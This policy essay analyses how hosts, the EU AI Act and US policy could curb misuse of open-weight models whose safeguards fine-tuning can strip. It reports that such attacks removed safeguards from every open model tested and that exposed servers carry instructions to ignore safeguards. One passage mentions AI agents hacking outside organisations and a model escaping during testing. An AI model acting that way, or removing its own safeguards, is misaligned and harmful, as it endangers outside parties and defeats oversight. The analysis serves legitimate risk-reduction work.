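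A sensible deadline would come in stages, most of which hosts already use. AWS stops new tuning at the start of the notice period, and Together redirects customers after three days. A host could take both steps immediately, re-test existing fine-tunes over the next two weeks, and then shut down the old version on both shared and dedicated machines. Two weeks is plenty of time to run automated tests, but a business that has to train and check a new model would find it very short. For a moderate weakness, the host could give customers whose fine-tunes pass the tests several more months.

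The replacement is the weakest part of the scheme. Together AI advises customers to compare a suggested replacement with their current model on quality, speed and cost, using some of their real traffic. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't test whether the new model resists fine-tuning any better. Often it won't, judging by the tests that Hossain and colleagues ran. Retiring a version for safety therefore makes sense mainly when it is clearly worse than its successor, for instance because it has dangerous knowledge that the developer later filtered out. If the successor's safeguards are just as easy to remove, the host would do better to leave the old version running and tighten the checks in its own tuning service.

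## How far hosts and legal orders can reduce the remaining risk

Even if every host retired a weak open model on the same day, people with their own copies could keep using it, and some of the hosts' former customers would get copies too. A rough formula shows how much misuse hosts could stop and where a legal order might help.

### A rough formula

Let $h$ be the share of a model's misuse that runs through hosts, and $p$ the share of that hosted misuse on hosts that apply the fix, for instance by retiring the weak version. Let $d$ be the share of the blocked misuse that moves elsewhere. Then the share of all misuse that stops is

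$$\text{reduction} = h \times p \times (1-d)$$

With invented values of $h$ = 0.6, $p$ = 0.7 and $d$ = 0.5, the hosts that apply the fix account for 42% of the misuse (0.6 × 0.7). Half of that moves elsewhere, so total misuse falls by 21%. The table shows the effect of improving one value while the other two stay the same.

| Value changed | Reduction after an improvement of 0.1 | Reduction at the best possible value |
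|---|---|---|
| $h$, share of misuse on hosts | 24.5% | 35% |
| $p$, share on hosts that act | 24% | 30% |
| $d$, share that moves elsewhere | 25.2% | 42% |

With these figures $d$ matters most, because $1-d$ is the smallest of the three factors. But $d$ should fall as $p$ rises, because nobody can move to another host if every host acts. If $p$ rises to 1 and $d$ falls to 0.3 as a result, the reduction is 42%, twice the original figure. This is a good argument for a common deadline.

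The formula counts acts of misuse without weighting them by harm, and it assumes the fix works completely wherever a host applies it. If a host replaces a weak version with one whose safeguards are just as easy to strip, the actual reduction is zero.

### How much misuse runs through hosts

Nobody appears to have measured $h$. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that businesses often use open models through hosts. Traffic figures from OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, aren't enough to determine $h$. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, notes that they leave out everything people run on their own machines, where small models are most useful.

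*Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning firm Censys, found 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Ollama is a program for running models locally. By default, it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so the scan found only servers whose owners had changed that setting. The total number of local installations is presumably much higher.

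Deliberate misuse may happen on the user's own computer more often than ordinary use does. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications it found as explicitly malicious. Ollama was mentioned in 43% of all the applications. Far fewer projects, only 77, used the network service of Venice.ai, a company that sells access to models without safeguards, or the model it had commissioned. An application that mentions Ollama may still run on a rented server, so this is only weak evidence that 0.6 is too high for small models.

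For very large models, $h$ could be much higher, because few people own the hardware to run them. The table combines the most common model size in the SentinelLABS scan with setups from two guides. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* comes from Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, and *Kimi K3* (2026) comes from the vLLM project, which makes software for serving models.

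| Model | Number of weights | Approximate memory for a compressed copy | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common size in the scan | 8 to 14 billion | 4 to 7 GB | One consumer graphics card |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 640 GB | One server with eight Nvidia H200 chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | At least 1,560 GB | Two such servers |

Spheron, a cloud company, warns that a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips can't load Kimi K3. The chip maker AMD says one server with eight of its MI355X chips has enough memory.

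Most people need a host to run the most capable open models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models take to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, was 93 days behind.

Someone with a modest budget can still avoid the hosts by renting hardware and running the model themselves. Hyperstack, which rents out computing hardware, ran Kimi K3 on 32 Nvidia H100 chips at $64 an hour, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after launch. This counts as local use in the formula because the customer chooses what to run, even though a cloud company owns the hardware.

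### Which hosts would act

A popular open model soon has many hosts. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* expected large platforms such as Databricks to offer Kimi K3 once its weights were public, alongside Moonshot's own service. Hosts already retire the same model at very different times. Somebody would also have to check the fix at each host, because Li, He and colleagues found that the same open model can differ between hosts in its variant, how much text it can handle and its reliability.

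Some hosts have no reason to cooperate. Venice.ai paid a developer to make a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests, and it charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its uncensored text model. A company that advertises a lack of safeguards is unlikely to retire a model because someone has found a new way to remove them.

This could make $p$ much lower than you would expect from the number of cooperating hosts, because $p$ is a share of misuse, not of ordinary traffic. For example, if hosts with 95% of a model's ordinary traffic retire it, but half of the hosted misuse takes place on the remaining hosts, $p$ is only 0.5.

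### Where blocked users go

Nobody appears to have tracked what misusers did after a host removed a model, so the evidence on $d$ is indirect. Some of it suggests that inconvenience deters people. 10a Labs found that developers published about 30 new applications a month that used models without safeguards in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025 as Ollama made these models easier to install, several months before an automated tool sharply increased the supply of new models without safeguards. If people start misusing models when it becomes easier, some will probably stop when it becomes harder.

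Blocked users still have many alternatives, including compressed copies that other users have published. People without suitable hardware may not need their own copy. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can use exposed Ollama servers at the owners' expense. It found about 5,000 capable servers that were online 87% of the time on average, and at least 201 servers with standard instructions to ignore safeguards. Blocked users can also switch to another open model. Hossain and colleagues stripped the safeguards from every open model they tested.

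Determined attackers are likely to use these alternatives, while many casual users won't bother. The invented figures in the next table show how much this difference matters.

| | Casual misuse | Determined attackers |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| $p$ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $d$ | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Reduction | 39% | 1% |

If casual users commit 90% of the misuse but determined attackers cause 80% of the harm, retirement by hosts reduces total misuse by about 35% and harm by only about 9%. It is therefore more useful against common, low-level abuse, such as harassment or crude scams, than against somebody planning a serious attack.

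### The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act

Public authorities can sometimes order what companies won't do voluntarily. In the European Union, the main power over general-purpose models belongs to the European Commission. Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a model's provider, normally its developer, to do any of the following where "necessary and appropriate":

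- comply with the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models, such as documentation;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU;
- restrict the model's supply on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The provider could offer, for example, to re-test all its customers' fine-tuned models by a set date.

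The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that refuses one risks a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

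In September, in response to a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Both companies mainly offer closed models, which they could shut down to comply with a recall.

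The Commission doesn't appear to have ordered the withdrawal of an open model. It probably has the legal power to do so, because supplying a model on the market can include giving it away. But the definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of the Act, also requires the supply to be part of a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to promote its paid service would probably meet that condition, but a hobbyist who uploads a copy with the safeguards removed probably would not.

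A fine-tuning attack on a small model is also unlikely to be a systemic risk, which the Act ties to a model's reach or to serious effects on matters such as public health and security. And the AI Office has limited capacity to investigate. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

### What a recall could do about downloaded weights

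The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products that people build from models. Withdrawal means measures meant to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means measures meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. If the same meanings apply to models, the developer of an open model could withdraw it by deleting the download page and asking hosts to stop serving it, and could recall it by asking everyone known to have a copy to delete it.

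Both definitions refer to what the measures *aim* to achieve, so a developer might comply by making a serious effort even if copies survive. The Commission could fine a developer for refusing to try, but an order to the developer doesn't by itself require people with copies to do anything. Many of those people are outside the EU.

According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open weights after release. It therefore encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

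The EU can also act against some harmful uses without tracing every copy of a model. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). This should make it easier to act against services built on abusive versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, because authorities wouldn't have to show that the underlying model poses a systemic risk.

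### US federal policy since 2024

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, assessed the risks of open weights and advised the government to monitor rather than restrict them. In its *Public Safety* chapter, it wrote that a release "cannot feasibly be reversed" and that developers and authorities may struggle to monitor modified models unless people upload them publicly. It found that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than public sources on the internet.

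Weights are just as hard to recall today, but the models are much more capable. NTIA's finding about weapons concerned the models of 2024, and nobody should rely on it for a model only three months behind today's best closed models. Moonshot itself thought Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability was worth reducing before it released the weights.

Federal rules have changed less. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework that specifically governed the development or release of open-weight models. By August 2026, the Trump administration had started a safety review programme for AI models. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the programme is voluntary and apparently excludes open weights. He considers it voluntary in name only, because the government could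 threaten uncooperative companies with export controls or other measures. The possibility of such threats gives officials some informal influence over developers, but this influence is much less definite than the Commission's power to request a withdrawal.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes gone further and required companies to delete models. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models the company had built with users' photos. NTIA's chapter links such cases to the difficulty of removing particular data from a trained model. These cases are a precedent for making a company delete its own copy of a model, but they concern how companies obtained or used data.

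### Can a ban work through platforms?

MacCarthy argues that the government should ban open models that fail a safety assessment, and that it could enforce the ban. People would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these companies. The ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary businesses and users would find them unattractive. MacCarthy compares this to gun control, which many governments consider worthwhile even though some criminals still get guns.

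AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says published weights spread around the world within minutes. If so, a US ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway.

MacCarthy is right that distribution has chokepoints. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes Hugging Face as approaching an "obligatory passage point" even for people who run models on their own machines, because the programs they use often fetch models from it. Three Hugging Face accounts made 52% of the compressed copies of stripped models that 10a Labs counted. Hugging Face could make new downloads considerably harder for casual users by blocking a model and its known derivatives.

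Peng's objection is stronger for small models that people have already downloaded. These models fit on a memory stick, and LLaMA spread over a peer-to-peer network that no platform controlled. Many of the Ollama servers that SentinelLABS found were on home networks, where no cloud company can switch them off. The researchers couldn't classify the networks behind 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method.

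For a model as large as Kimi K3, the ban looks more practical, because running it takes data-centre hardware and few companies rent out enough of it. But a company that rents out whole machines doesn't necessarily know which models its customers run. The government would have to make these companies check, and honest customers would lose some privacy.

Timing matters at least as much as size. MacCarthy wants the government to assess models before release, when only the company has a copy and a ban could keep the weights private. By the time a fine-tuning attack is discovered, people have already downloaded the weights. A ban at that point could still reduce the number of new users and hosts, but the people most likely to misuse the model may already have it.

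MacCarthy concedes that foreign companies and data centres are a gap, and proposes cooperation with other countries, especially China. China's position matters because Chinese models account for 41% of downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026). Özcan and colleagues found that China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open and closed models, but concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Agreement between countries would also leave out many smaller developers. Hugging Face found that about half of downloads are of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country, so authorities may not know whom to order to withdraw them.
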